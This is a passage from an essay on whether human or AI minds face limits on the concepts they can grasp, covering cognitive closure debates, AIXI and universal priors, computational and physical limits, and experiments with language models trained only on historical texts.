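Many scientists accept the first premise, though nobody has proved it. The second premise is true if we ignore fatigue and death, and the formal limits on computation apply to machines too. The last step is the problem, as the earlier example of the clerk who follows rules without understanding them suggests.

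A computer might produce a proof a million lines long, in which each line is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a simple rule. For example, if the proof already contains "A" and "if A then B", the next line may be "B". A mathematician who checks one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year will finish in a little over eight years. She will then know that the theorem follows from the axioms, but she may have no idea why. To find out whether it would still hold after a small change to one assumption, she may have to wait for another proof and check that too.

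A small theorem illustrates what she is missing. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. This is easy to check with algebra, because adding the next odd number to *n*² gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)². It can also be seen in a picture. A 3-by-3 square of dots becomes a 4-by-4 square when a row is added along one side, a column along an adjacent side and a dot in the corner. That takes seven more dots, the next odd number. Someone who has seen this can use the idea in new cases, such as quickly working out 7 + 9 + 11. The sum is a 6-by-6 square with a 3-by-3 square missing from one corner, so the answer is 36 − 9 = 27.

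Years after a long proof first appears, mathematicians often find an idea behind it that a human can hold in mind. Nobody knows whether every long proof has such an idea. *The nature of properly human mathematics* (2022) points out that studying the limits of human understanding requires estimating both human abilities and the complexity of what people investigate.

A defender of Deutsch can reply that the mathematician carried out the wrong computation. Checking a proof is different from whatever happens in a mind that understands it, and by the third step she could carry out that computation too. But if she did it on paper, she would again be following rules without knowing what they were about. The mind she was simulating might understand the theorem, but she still would not.

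The argument works only if the relevant computation takes place in the person's own brain, as part of how she thinks. Learning does change brains in this way, so Deutsch's conclusion could still be true. But universality does not prove it, because the conclusion depends on how much a human brain can learn, which is an empirical question. People cope with a small working memory by combining items into chunks, so the concept most likely to be inaccessible would be one relating many quantities that cannot be combined this way. Nobody has identified such a concept or shown that none exists.

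Even if a version of the argument were sound, people would still have to find the concepts. A universal computer can run any program, but someone has to write the program first.

### Tools and collaboration

Some critics of McGinn accept that people may fail to grasp a true theory intuitively, but deny that this prevents them from finding it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory from having an intuitive grasp of it. They argue that McGinn's evidence, which is how baffled people feel when they think about consciousness, concerns only intuitive grasp. People might find the correct theory and still be baffled by it.

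Boudry and colleagues illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube. Mathematicians can rarely, if ever, picture one, but they can work out its properties. Each corner has four coordinates, each either 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴ = 16 corners. Four edges meet at each corner and every edge joins two corners, so there are 16 × 4 ÷ 2 = 32 edges. Mathematicians can apply the same reasoning to a five-dimensional shape, so they have the concept even without the picture. The woman checking the million-line proof, by contrast, has nothing she can apply elsewhere.

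Boudry and colleagues also object that philosophers such as McGinn consider a single brain working alone. Humans cannot see ultraviolet light, but they can build instruments that detect it. Climate scientists cannot model the climate in their heads, so they use equations and computers. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though the scientific community does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this distributed comprehension and considers it a prejudice to think that only individuals can understand things.

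If human understanding has limits, Boudry and colleagues expect them to feel like a swamp, making progress slower and more expensive without ever quite stopping it. Their main example is quantum mechanics. Richard Feynman said that nobody understands it, yet experienced physicists often sense that a result is wrong before doing the calculation. They acquired this sense by practising the mathematics and borrowing comparisons from more familiar subjects, such as waves. New comparisons can also build on old ones. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, a picture that people had once found strange itself.

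Boudry and colleagues conclude that anyone who declares a problem permanently unsolvable must show that no possible combination of tools would help. Dennett adds that stating such a problem already helps people start investigating it. These are good replies to McGinn, who claims to know that one particular problem is beyond us, but they are weaker against someone who merely suspects that some concepts are inaccessible. Optimists have not shown that some combination of tools will always work, and their record of past successes has the bias revealed by Wolpert's question.

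Collaboration also makes it less clear who holds a concept. If a thousand physicists each understand one part of a theory and nobody understands how the parts fit together, the group may make excellent predictions, but it resembles the clerk and the paper. AI makes this problem worse, because if a superintelligence counts as one of our tools, humans with tools can trivially represent anything it can. That would do little to help a person who had to decide whether to follow its advice.

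### What dogs and chimpanzees show

Most arguments for inaccessible concepts appeal to animals. Wolpert suspects that his dog could never conceive of some concepts. McGinn says that monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and that humans may be able to grasp things that monkeys cannot. The argument is that humans evolved as other animals did, so there are probably things we cannot grasp either.

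Dennett objects that a monkey cannot even understand the question to which electrons are the answer, whereas people can ask how the brain produces consciousness. McGinn had partly anticipated this objection, noting that children can sometimes appreciate a problem without being able to formulate the solution. Being able to ask a question is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that we can understand the answer. Dennett's objection also does not apply to the questions that interest Wolpert, which nobody can ask.

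How much the analogy shows depends on how humans differ from other animals. Charles Darwin thought the difference was one of degree. In 2008 Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that it was one of kind, because only humans reason about relations between relations. In one test of this ability, an animal is shown a pair of identical objects, such as two cups, and must choose another identical pair, such as two shoes, over a pair that does not match. In 1997 Roger Thompson, David Oden and Sarah Boysen reported that chimpanzees could do this if they had already learned tokens for "same" and "different". Penn and his colleagues thought the chimpanzees might only have noticed how varied each pair looked.

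If Penn and his colleagues are right, human and animal minds differ in kind. Boudry and colleagues suggest that animals may resemble adding machines, which can do only a few things, while humans resemble universal computers. In that case, a dog's failure to understand prime numbers is almost no evidence about human limits, just as an adding machine's limits are no evidence about a laptop's. But there could still be another difference in kind, between humans and more capable minds. Ruling that out would require something like Deutsch's argument, which has the gap described above.

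If the difference is one of degree, the analogy fits humans better, because we would then be somewhere on a range, and it would be surprising if we were at the top. But a difference of degree may affect only how long learning takes or how much help the learner needs. If tokens helped chimpanzees succeed at a task they would otherwise have failed, better symbols might do the same for people. Dogs, however, do not learn about prime numbers no matter how much help they get. Their failure is good evidence that cognitive closure occurs in nature, and therefore that the idea makes sense, but it is poor evidence about whether closure occurs in humans.

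The comparison also mixes differences in brains with differences in culture. The human has usually had years of schooling and inherited thousands of years of mathematics, while the dog has had neither. A person who grew up without number words would not know what a prime number was, but could probably learn.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the ladder picture that usually comes with the animal analogy, in which rats rank below dogs, dogs below humans, and humans below a superintelligence. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no objective way to weight them, so they think any single score for general intelligence is arbitrary.

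Whether an AI system or a person scores higher overall can depend on how much each skill counts. Suppose the system scores 9 for proving theorems and 3 for interpreting everyday scenes, while the person scores 5 and 6. If both skills count equally, the system has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. If interpreting scenes counts twice as much as proving theorems, the person has the higher average, about 5.7 against 5.

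Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence familiar or strange depending on how much it resembles ours. They expect AI to remain strange, with superhuman abilities in some areas, subhuman abilities in others, and occasional mistakes that hardly any human would make. Part of their evidence comes from programs that classify images. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no difference, yet the program gives a completely different answer. Some critics concluded that such programs had not learned real concepts.

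In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered pictures to fool one program, labelled each picture with the program's wrong answer, and trained a new program on the results. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new program did far better than chance on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify objects, even though people cannot see them. Since these patterns work on new pictures, they have one of the marks of a concept. Researchers can still produce and measure them, much as they do with ultraviolet light.

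This makes it more plausible that AI systems will have concepts we lack, even if they are no more advanced than we are. We may still be able to learn those concepts. Chess grandmasters, for instance, have learned some of the concepts that researchers extracted from AlphaZero.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that a mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much more likely than a system that outperforms people at virtually everything. Their argument for this is less convincing. If the AI system in the example scored 9 and 7, it would beat the person however much each skill counted, so a system can be superior to us even if there is no single scale. A mind with a different architecture will probably have a different pattern of abilities, as they argue, but it could still be better than us even at what it does worst. The best chess programs beat every human, although chess programs work very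 differently from human players and have weaknesses of their own.

The philosophical arguments are more convincing about how to interpret tests. We can't conclude from a bizarre mistake that a system lacks intelligence in general, or from a high IQ score that it has broad abilities. Similarly, a system that miscounts the objects in a photograph might still have a mathematical concept that no human has thought of.

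## What the mathematics of learning says about limits on thought

Mathematicians can define a learner exactly and prove which ideas it could reach, while philosophers who argue about cognitive closure have to guess how human minds form concepts. But the strongest mathematical results concern idealised learners that nobody could build. The best known is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000.

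### How AIXI learns and acts

AIXI acts in a world with unknown rules. After each action it receives an observation and a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. It considers every computable hypothesis about the rules, meaning every one that a computer program could simulate.

AIXI's prior gives each hypothesis a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that expresses it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more. Shane Legg and Hutter show why this matters in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), using the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The obvious rule, 2*k* for the number in position *k*, gives 10 as the next number. But the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 fits the same four numbers equally well and gives 58. AIXI favors 10 because the first rule takes a shorter program.

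After each observation, AIXI multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave the observation. If one hypothesis gave it a probability of 0.9 and another gave it 0.3, the first one's weight triples relative to the second's. To choose an action, AIXI works out what each hypothesis predicts for every possible course of action, averages the results by weight and picks the action with the highest expected long-term reward. It explores only when it expects that learning something will increase its later reward.

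Ray Solomonoff published the predictive half of this scheme in 1964. If a program generates a sequence of 0s and 1s, the learner's total number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of that program's length, however long the sequence continues. No computable concept is inaccessible to this learner, because every computable hypothesis starts with some weight.

### Scoring agents across all environments

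Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define a measure of intelligence for any agent:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(*m*)) × V(π, *m*), summed over every environment *m* in E

- π is the agent, and Υ(π) is its score.
- E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. An environment includes both the rules of a world and the task, since it determines what earns a reward.
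- K(*m*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes *m*.
- V(π, *m*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in *m*.

Suppose, unrealistically, that there were only two environments, one 3 bits long and the other 6. A specialist that earns nothing in the first and the full reward in the second scores 1/64, or about 0.016. A mediocre generalist that earns half the reward in both scores 0.5/8 + 0.5/64, or about 0.070. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rate the chess computer Deep Blue below a very simple program that just keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

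AIXI has the highest possible score. The score counts only rewards, so, like the performance-based definitions of superintelligence, it does not require an agent to have any particular concept.

Not everyone accepts the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) approves of measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Genewein and colleagues mention a related criticism, that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours. The formula is best understood as a precise statement of one assumption about which worlds matter.

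### Why nobody can build AIXI

To find K, a computer would need to find the shortest program that produces a given output. It could try programs in order of length, but some never stop running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine in every case whether another will stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could write a second program that applied the first to the second's own code and then did the opposite of what the first predicted, so the prediction would always be wrong.

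A computer can still improve its estimate of K whenever it finds a shorter program, but it can't in general determine whether an even shorter one exists. This is one reason Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call turning the measure into a practical test "not straightforward".

Planning would be infeasible on any real computer even if K were known. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, looking 20 steps ahead means considering 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, sequences. Researchers have written programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computation, but Genewein and colleagues note that the brute-force versions need very rapidly increasing amounts of computation to improve steadily.

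The ideal learner AIXI also gives no weight to worlds that contain another AIXI, because it considers only computable worlds and is not itself computable. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theory to agents that can reason about others like themselves.

### What a different language costs a learner

The length of a program depends on the programming language. The *invariance theorem* limits how much this matters. For any two universal languages A and B, there is a constant *c* such that

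K_B(*x*) ≤ K_A(*x*) + *c* for every *x*

The constant *c* is the length of an interpreter, a program written in B that runs programs written in A. A learner that uses B can put the interpreter in front of any program written in A, so expressing an idea in B takes at most *c* more bits than in A.

An AI system could be bounded by human concepts in two senses. It might use a universal language in which familiar human ideas are short and unfamiliar ones are long. It could then reach any computable hypothesis, but would need more evidence to favor the unfamiliar ones. Or it might have a hard constraint that gives some hypotheses zero weight. Because learning multiplies weights, no amount of evidence could then raise them above zero.

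A learner's language can greatly change the weight it first gives a hypothesis, because each extra bit needed to state the hypothesis halves that weight. Suppose one hypothesis takes 20 bits to state in one learner's language and 60 in another's, while a rival takes 20 bits in both. The first learner starts by giving the two hypotheses equal weight. The second gives the rival 2⁴⁰ times as much, about a trillion to one.

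Now suppose the hypothesis is true and each observation is twice as likely under it as under the rival. Each observation then supplies one bit of evidence and halves the odds in the rival's favour. The second learner needs 40 more observations than the first to rate the two equally, a negligible number for a learner with plenty of data. After another ten, it favours the true hypothesis by about a thousand to one.

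That calculation assumes that the learner is already considering the hypothesis. AIXI considers every hypothesis, but a real learner has to find them. A computer that tests a million programs a second would get through all of the roughly two million programs of up to 20 bits in about two seconds. It would need about 73,000 years for those of up to 60 bits, because there are about 2⁴⁰ times as many. A prior derived from human ideas can therefore add little to the evidence a learner needs but a great deal to the search. In the terms used here, the hypothesis is hard for the second learner to find but not inaccessible.

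A computer a million times faster would finish in about 27 days, but working in stages helps far more. If the 40 extra bits came in four 10-bit parts, and each part improved predictions enough for the learner to notice, it would have to try only about 4 × 2¹⁰, or 4,096, possibilities. People seem to have reached many difficult ideas this way, by building on earlier ones. The hardest concepts to find would be those whose parts are useless until all of them are in place.

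A new concept can also save more bits than it takes to define. If the 40 bits define a vocabulary that is useful for many problems, the learner needs to find it only once. Newton's concept of force, for example, shortened the combined description of how carts, apples and the Moon move.

### An agent that never tests its assumptions

The second learner recovers after 40 observations because they arrive regardless of what it does. But an agent's actions influence what it observes, so a much smaller bias can become permanent. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI as an agent.

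"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior". This prior gives a large weight to the hypothesis that the world will behave normally as long as the agent follows a certain rule, and that the agent will never get any reward again once it breaks the rule. While the agent obeys, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so the evidence never counts against it. If this hypothesis has 100 times the combined weight of the ordinary ones, and rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent expects at most 1/101, or about 0.0099, from breaking the rule. It will therefore obey as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

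AIXI with this prior can behave absurdly. If the task is to predict a series of 0s and 1s, and the rule is right one time in three, AIXI will follow the rule forever, even though tossing a coin would be right half the time.

Overcoming a ratio of 100 to 1 takes less than 7 bits of evidence, compared with 40 in the earlier example. No hypothesis has zero weight, so this is formally a soft constraint, but it works like a hard one because the agent never collects the evidence that would overcome it. Leike and Hutter chose the prior to cause trouble, and they call the languages behind it unnatural, but the mechanism is more ordinary. Luchins's students also kept using a method that worked well enough, so they had no reason to look for a better one.

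Nobody has found a principled way to choose the language for the prior. Leike and Hutter describe a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller to rank languages by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation does not converge. The choice of language also affects the Legg-Hutter measure. AIXI scores close to the minimum in some languages, and any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores close to the maximum in at least one language. This gives mathematical support to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's claim that there is no objective way to weight different tasks.

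Extra exploration reduces the problem. In one method, Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as though it were true. But Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an agent that explores enough to overcome any such prior, has to take actions that it expects to bring extreme losses or danger.

### Why useful search needs assumptions

A learner with no preferences at all could not learn anything. Suppose it considers all sequences of ten 0s and 1s equally likely, and the first nine digits turn out to be 0. Two sequences remain possible, one ending in 0 and the other in 1, and they are still equally likely, so the nine observations have taught it nothing about the tenth digit.

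Stronger assumptions make learning faster but can also make it fail. A learner that considers only straight lines needs two exact measurements to settle on one. If it measures how far a stone has fallen after one and two seconds, it gets roughly 5 and 20 metres and predicts 35 metres after three. The actual distance is about 45 metres. Further measurements won't help, because the distance grows with the square of the time and no straight line fits. A learner that preferred straight lines but could also consider curves would soon switch to a curve.

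AI systems face the same trade-off. Genewein and colleagues give a language model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, as an example of a hard constraint. Getting past it requires changing the model's design.

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that general methods which exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge, which could suggest that assumptions are needed only temporarily. Genewein and colleagues reply that giving brute-force search more power fails on almost everything beyond toy problems, even chess, and that progress came from searching more efficiently. The two positions are compatible if systems learn their assumptions from data, as self-play programs and language models largely do. But a language model's data come mostly from people, so the abstraction barrier remains an open question.

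Physics makes a blind search for long programs hopeless for any thinker. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The Sun's energy output in a year would be enough for about 4 × 10⁵⁴ erasures. If testing a program took only one erasure, this would be enough to test every program of up to about 180 bits, or about 23 typed characters. Colder computers, or ones that avoid erasing bits, could go further, and a quantum computer could search in far fewer steps. But the resources needed would still grow exponentially with the length of the program. A superintelligence would therefore need good assumptions about where to look, just as people do.

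### Limits that apply to every thinker

Turing's result about programs that never stop applies to both people and machines. So does Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Both results rule out a method that works in every case, but they do not rule out solving a particular one. Programmers, for example, often prove that their own programs will stop.

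Complexity theory deals with problems that a computer can solve in principle but perhaps not in a reasonable time. In 3-SAT, for example, the solver must set variables to true or false to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations. A computer testing a billion billion of them per second would need about 40,000 years, and one a million times faster could handle only 20 more variables in the same time. Some methods are faster than trying every combination, but computer scientists long assumed that in the worst case the time must still grow exponentially with the number of variables, an assumption called the exponential time hypothesis.

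The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) may be false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an algorithm faster than the hypothesis allows, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Anthropic made a similar claim. Both companies published computer-checkable versions of their proofs, but NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported that independent researchers had not yet verified them. The computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need re-examination. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler refutation.

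The new algorithm would not settle whether 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, which is equivalent to the P versus NP problem. But the episode shows that some supposed limits on computation are conjectures that a better idea can overturn. New ideas can also confirm limits. In November, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that some easily defined mathematical expressions cannot be calculated efficiently using ordinary arithmetic. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reported that Anthropic's proof had passed outside machine checks, though there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians.

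The speed of light limits how closely the parts of a large mind can work together. A signal takes at least 0.04 seconds to travel the length of the Earth's diameter. A computer that size could do a lot of work locally in that time, so it might function more like a collective than a single thinker.

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead it can be predicted. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, an initial error *e* becomes *e* × 2^*t* after *t* days. Measurements 1,000 times more precise make *e* 1,000 times smaller, but since 2¹⁰ is 1,024, they extend the useful forecast by only about ten days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten days. Greater intelligence could improve the measurements and the model of the weather but would not remove the exponential growth.

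An agent can often succeed without a long-range forecast. Someone who doesn't know whether it will rain in a month can still build a roof. An agent can also predict averages, such as a region's usual rainfall, when individual days are unpredictable, and it can steer a chaotic system by repeatedly measuring it and making small corrections. Chaos therefore limits an agent that can keep responding less than one that must predict far ahead and act only once.

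Genewein and colleagues warn that such limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could achieve a specific feat, such as curing ageing or simulating a whole human brain. Most results in complexity theory concern exact answers in the worst case, but a good approximation is often enough. Ruling out a feat would usually require a proof that even approximate solutions are too hard to find.

For a few problems, mathematicians have proved limits on how good a fast approximation can be. In 3-SAT, each condition involves three different true-or-false variables and fails for only one of their eight possible combinations, so random guessing satisfies seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can guarantee a larger share in every case where all the conditions can be satisfied together. For many other problems, Genewein and colleagues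 say, the only way to learn how good an approximation can be may be to find it and run it. Nobody has yet stated "cure ageing" as a mathematical problem precise enough for such a theorem to apply.

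## Whether models trained on human text can go beyond human concepts

A language model learns mostly from what people have written, so its prior strongly favours human concepts. The mathematics of learning does not settle whether this prior makes unfamiliar concepts impossible to find or only harder to find. According to the abstraction barrier hypothesis, they are impossible to find.

Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as a possible obstacle to superintelligence and leave open whether it exists. The model in their pre-Newtonian thought experiment would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism, which general relativity builds on. People formed these concepts by observing the world and testing their ideas against it, and then wrote down the results. A model learns the results without going through the process. If the barrier exists, high test scores show that models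 have mastered what people can already state and check, and progress could slow once they have absorbed it.

The thought experiment is demanding, though, since nobody in 1680 could have reasoned their way to general relativity either. Physicists took until 1915 to develop it, and they needed new instruments and many intermediate concepts. A fairer test would require only the next step, such as the concept of force, and would let the model make observations.

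Genewein and colleagues think that a large group of AI systems might far outperform human organisations even if the barrier holds for every individual system. They think that getting past the barrier may require AI to form concepts from raw sensor data and test them by acting in the world.

They also ask whether a superintelligence would be super-creative. In their view, AI achievements so far, including AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures, mostly belong to Boden's combinational and exploratory kinds of creativity. They suggest that transformational creativity may be the hallmark of superintelligence, and cite a test proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which is whether an AI system with the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. Hassabis said in 2025 that it clearly could not. But a system could meet their own definition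 without transformational creativity, by exploring existing spaces extremely well.

### Lerchner's argument about experience

The report credits the hypothesis to Alexander Lerchner, one of its co-authors, whose own argument is more radical. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation cannot produce consciousness. According to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026), he says that his findings do not represent his employer's views. His argument goes roughly as follows:

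1. A mind forms a concept such as "red" by extracting what many experiences have in common.
2. The physical states of a computer have no meaning of their own. The same sequence of voltages could represent a melody or a series of share prices, depending on how someone reads it.
3. An agent that already has experiences and concepts must therefore assign the meanings. Lerchner calls this agent the mapmaker.
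4. Computation depends on a mapmaker, so it cannot be what creates one.

Suppose a program sorts photographs by colour and puts the red ones together. Lerchner says the program has found a statistical cluster, which is a concept only if the program also experiences red.

This does not show that AI cannot make discoveries, and Lerchner expects that highly capable AI could exist without consciousness. A machine might group particles by a property no physicist has named and use the grouping to predict new experiments correctly. By the definition used here, it would have a new concept. Lerchner would say that it has a useful cluster, and that the concept first exists when a physicist grasps it. The machine can do the same things under either description. His argument implies the abstraction barrier only if finding such groupings requires experience, which is a separate claim that needs its own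 evidence.

Some critics reply that he settles the question by making experience part of the definition of having a concept. Others question his comparison with photosynthesis. A computer that simulates photosynthesis makes no glucose, as he points out, but a computer that simulates someone doing a sum still gets the answer. Scientific concepts are useful largely because of the answers they give, so in this respect they are more like sums than photosynthesis.

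Another reply is that the mapmaker is just part of the brain, and that a computer could do the same work. Lerchner would object that this assumes computation exists without anyone to interpret it. Bishop and Nasuto (2026) largely agree with him in *From Maps to Metabolism*. They argue that physical facts alone do not determine which computation a system performs, because an observer has to choose how to divide up the system's states and where to draw its boundaries.

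Even if they are right about that, an observer's choice does not determine whether a machine's predictions succeed. *General agents contain world models* (2025) offers a proof that an agent able to pursue goals flexibly must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Lerchner accepts that machines can build detailed models, and that sensors and motors can connect a robot's symbols to the things they refer to. Those abilities are most of what an AI would need to make a scientific discovery. No experiment on discovery could refute his claim about experience, but the claim that there is an abstraction barrier would be refuted if a system trained on human products formed a concept that those products did not contain.

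### Einstein's route to general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) uses the detailed history of Hassabis's test case to argue that large language models lack abduction. Abduction is reasoning that proposes an explanation for something puzzling, as a doctor does when she infers an illness from an unusual symptom. It differs from deduction, which works out what follows from a rule, and induction, which finds a rule that fits many cases.

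Zahavy argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Newton's theory fitted the data so well. Experiments had shown that the mass that resists acceleration equals the mass that gravity acts on, to about one part in a billion. The known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit turned about 43 arcseconds (0.012 degrees) a century more than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers suspected that an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, was the cause. A system that learned only by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost nothing to correct, and might also have explained the anomaly by assuming an extra planet.

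Zahavy credits models with much more ability at deduction. He thinks a current model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even avoid a mistake that delayed Einstein by two years. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came close to the right equations, but rejected them because they wrongly believed they did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity was weak.

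Zahavy thinks a model could not arrive at the assumptions. In 1907 Einstein realised that a person falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. In a closed box accelerating through empty space, by contrast, released objects would all seem to fall at the same rate, as they do on Earth. Einstein proposed that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which became the equivalence principle. He reached it by imagining physical sensations, and Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a step. Zahavy recommends giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act, such as those DeepMind's Genie generates.

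The history supports Zahavy's point that fitting data was not enough, but it gives much less support to the claim that language models are incapable of the step Einstein took. Besides prediction errors, another clue was that Newton's absolute time conflicted with the constant speed of light in electromagnetic theory, and Zahavy thinks an AI could notice this. The equality of inertial and gravitational mass was well known, and people had often described what falling feels like. Einstein said that he thought in images more than in words, but that doesn't show whether someone else could have found the idea differently.

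Zahavy also says that ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples, requires abduction. By December 2024, OpenAI's o3 had scored 87.5% on the first version of ARC using a large amount of computing. He replies that ARC involves no physical simulation. If that is the difference, models lack simulation but may be capable of abduction in general. Einstein's step is also an extreme test, since hardly any physicists made it either. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences and says that mathematics, where AI systems produced many new results in 2026, may need a different kind of simulation.

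### Predicting text and learning from experience

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model that learns from human text does not have to stop at the level of the people who wrote it. An author can choose two prime numbers, multiply them and write "8051 = 83 × 97". To predict what follows "8051 =", a model has to find the factors, which is harder than multiplying. Similarly, a model has to predict the result of an experiment that the scientist only had to write down.

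Text also contains observations that its writers could not explain. Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of Mars in the late sixteenth century, believing that planets moved in combinations of circles. Johannes Kepler later found that the same data fit an ellipse. A model trained on Brahe's tables would predict them better if it found the ellipse too, so training even on pre-Newtonian text would to some extent favor going beyond pre-Newtonian concepts.

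The benefit of learning the right concept may be too small to affect training. Suppose one token in a million comes from such tables, and the concept would reduce the log-loss on those tokens from 4.6 to 0.7. The average loss would fall by only about 0.000004. Training might never achieve such a small improvement, especially if a rough shortcut already provides most of it.

In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network that learns to predict well also learns the right concept. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted planets' positions accurately, then trained it a little further to output the forces on them. The forces did not follow Newton's law of gravitation, and the formulas that best described them made no physical sense. In 2022 Pablo Lemos and colleagues recovered that law from about 30 years of data on the real solar system, but they built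 Newton's second and third laws into their network, so it started with the concept of force.

David Silver and Richard Sutton agree that human data limit what AI can achieve, but think AI can get past that limit. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they imagine training a system to copy human reasoning from different points in history. A system trained on the reasoning of five thousand years ago might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits, while one trained on the reasoning of three hundred years ago might use Newtonian mechanics. People advanced by acting on the world and seeing what happened, and Silver and Sutton want AI agents to learn the same way over long periods. They also want rewards to come from measured results, such as a patient's heart rate, because human judges may not reward ideas whose value they cannot see.

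Reinforcement learning of this kind has worked well where feedback is quick and easy to get, as it was for AlphaZero. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more, using software that checked each one. Feedback on a theory of gravity comes much more slowly. Silver and Sutton give a good reason to think that learning from experience can go beyond human concepts, but they have not shown how much experience it would take to form a new scientific concept.

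### Models trained on old books

Researchers have begun to build models like the one in the pre-Newtonian thought experiment. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on English texts from 1700 to 1913. In principle, researchers could give such a model the evidence that physicists had in 1913 and see whether it reached general relativity.

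Too little text survives from before Newton to run the thought experiment as stated, with as much text as a modern model gets. After cleaning, Luo and colleagues had about 54 billion tokens, whereas Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, over 600 times as many. Luo and colleagues' collection also starts after Newton published his laws in 1687, and much less text survives from before then.

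TypewriterLM consequently performs poorly on general tests. It scored 27.9% on the harder part of a set of school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%. Talkie-1930, a larger model trained on text from before 1931, scored 35.6%, and a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 51.6%. Old texts lack some of the science these questions require, which explains part of the gap. But a model that struggles with school science would probably fail to discover relativity anyway, so its failure would be weak evidence for the abstraction barrier.

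A success would also be hard to interpret, because modern knowledge can leak into the training data. Luo and colleagues report that Talkie-1930 correctly named who was US president in 1936. Another model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google". Modern knowledge can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions. Luo and colleagues took all of TypewriterLM's example answers from old texts, but Claude Opus, a current model, wrote the instructions for the smaller of their two sets. People checked those instructions for modern knowledge. A discovery test would have the same problem, since asking what follows if all observers measure the same speed of light would give the model one of Einstein's assumptions.

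To check their cutoff, Luo and colleagues measured different models' surprise, meaning how improbable each model rated a text, on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's changed little. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a classical Chinese model with a cutoff of 1840 whose surprise rose gradually for later events, starting before 1840, partly because the court chronicles in its training data ended in 1820. A model whose training data included the test work showed a similar rise of 9%. Rising surprise therefore does not prove that a model's training data excludes text from after its cutoff. These measurements also only establish what information a model lacks, which would need to be done before testing whether it can make discoveries.

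### Whether a model can discover zero

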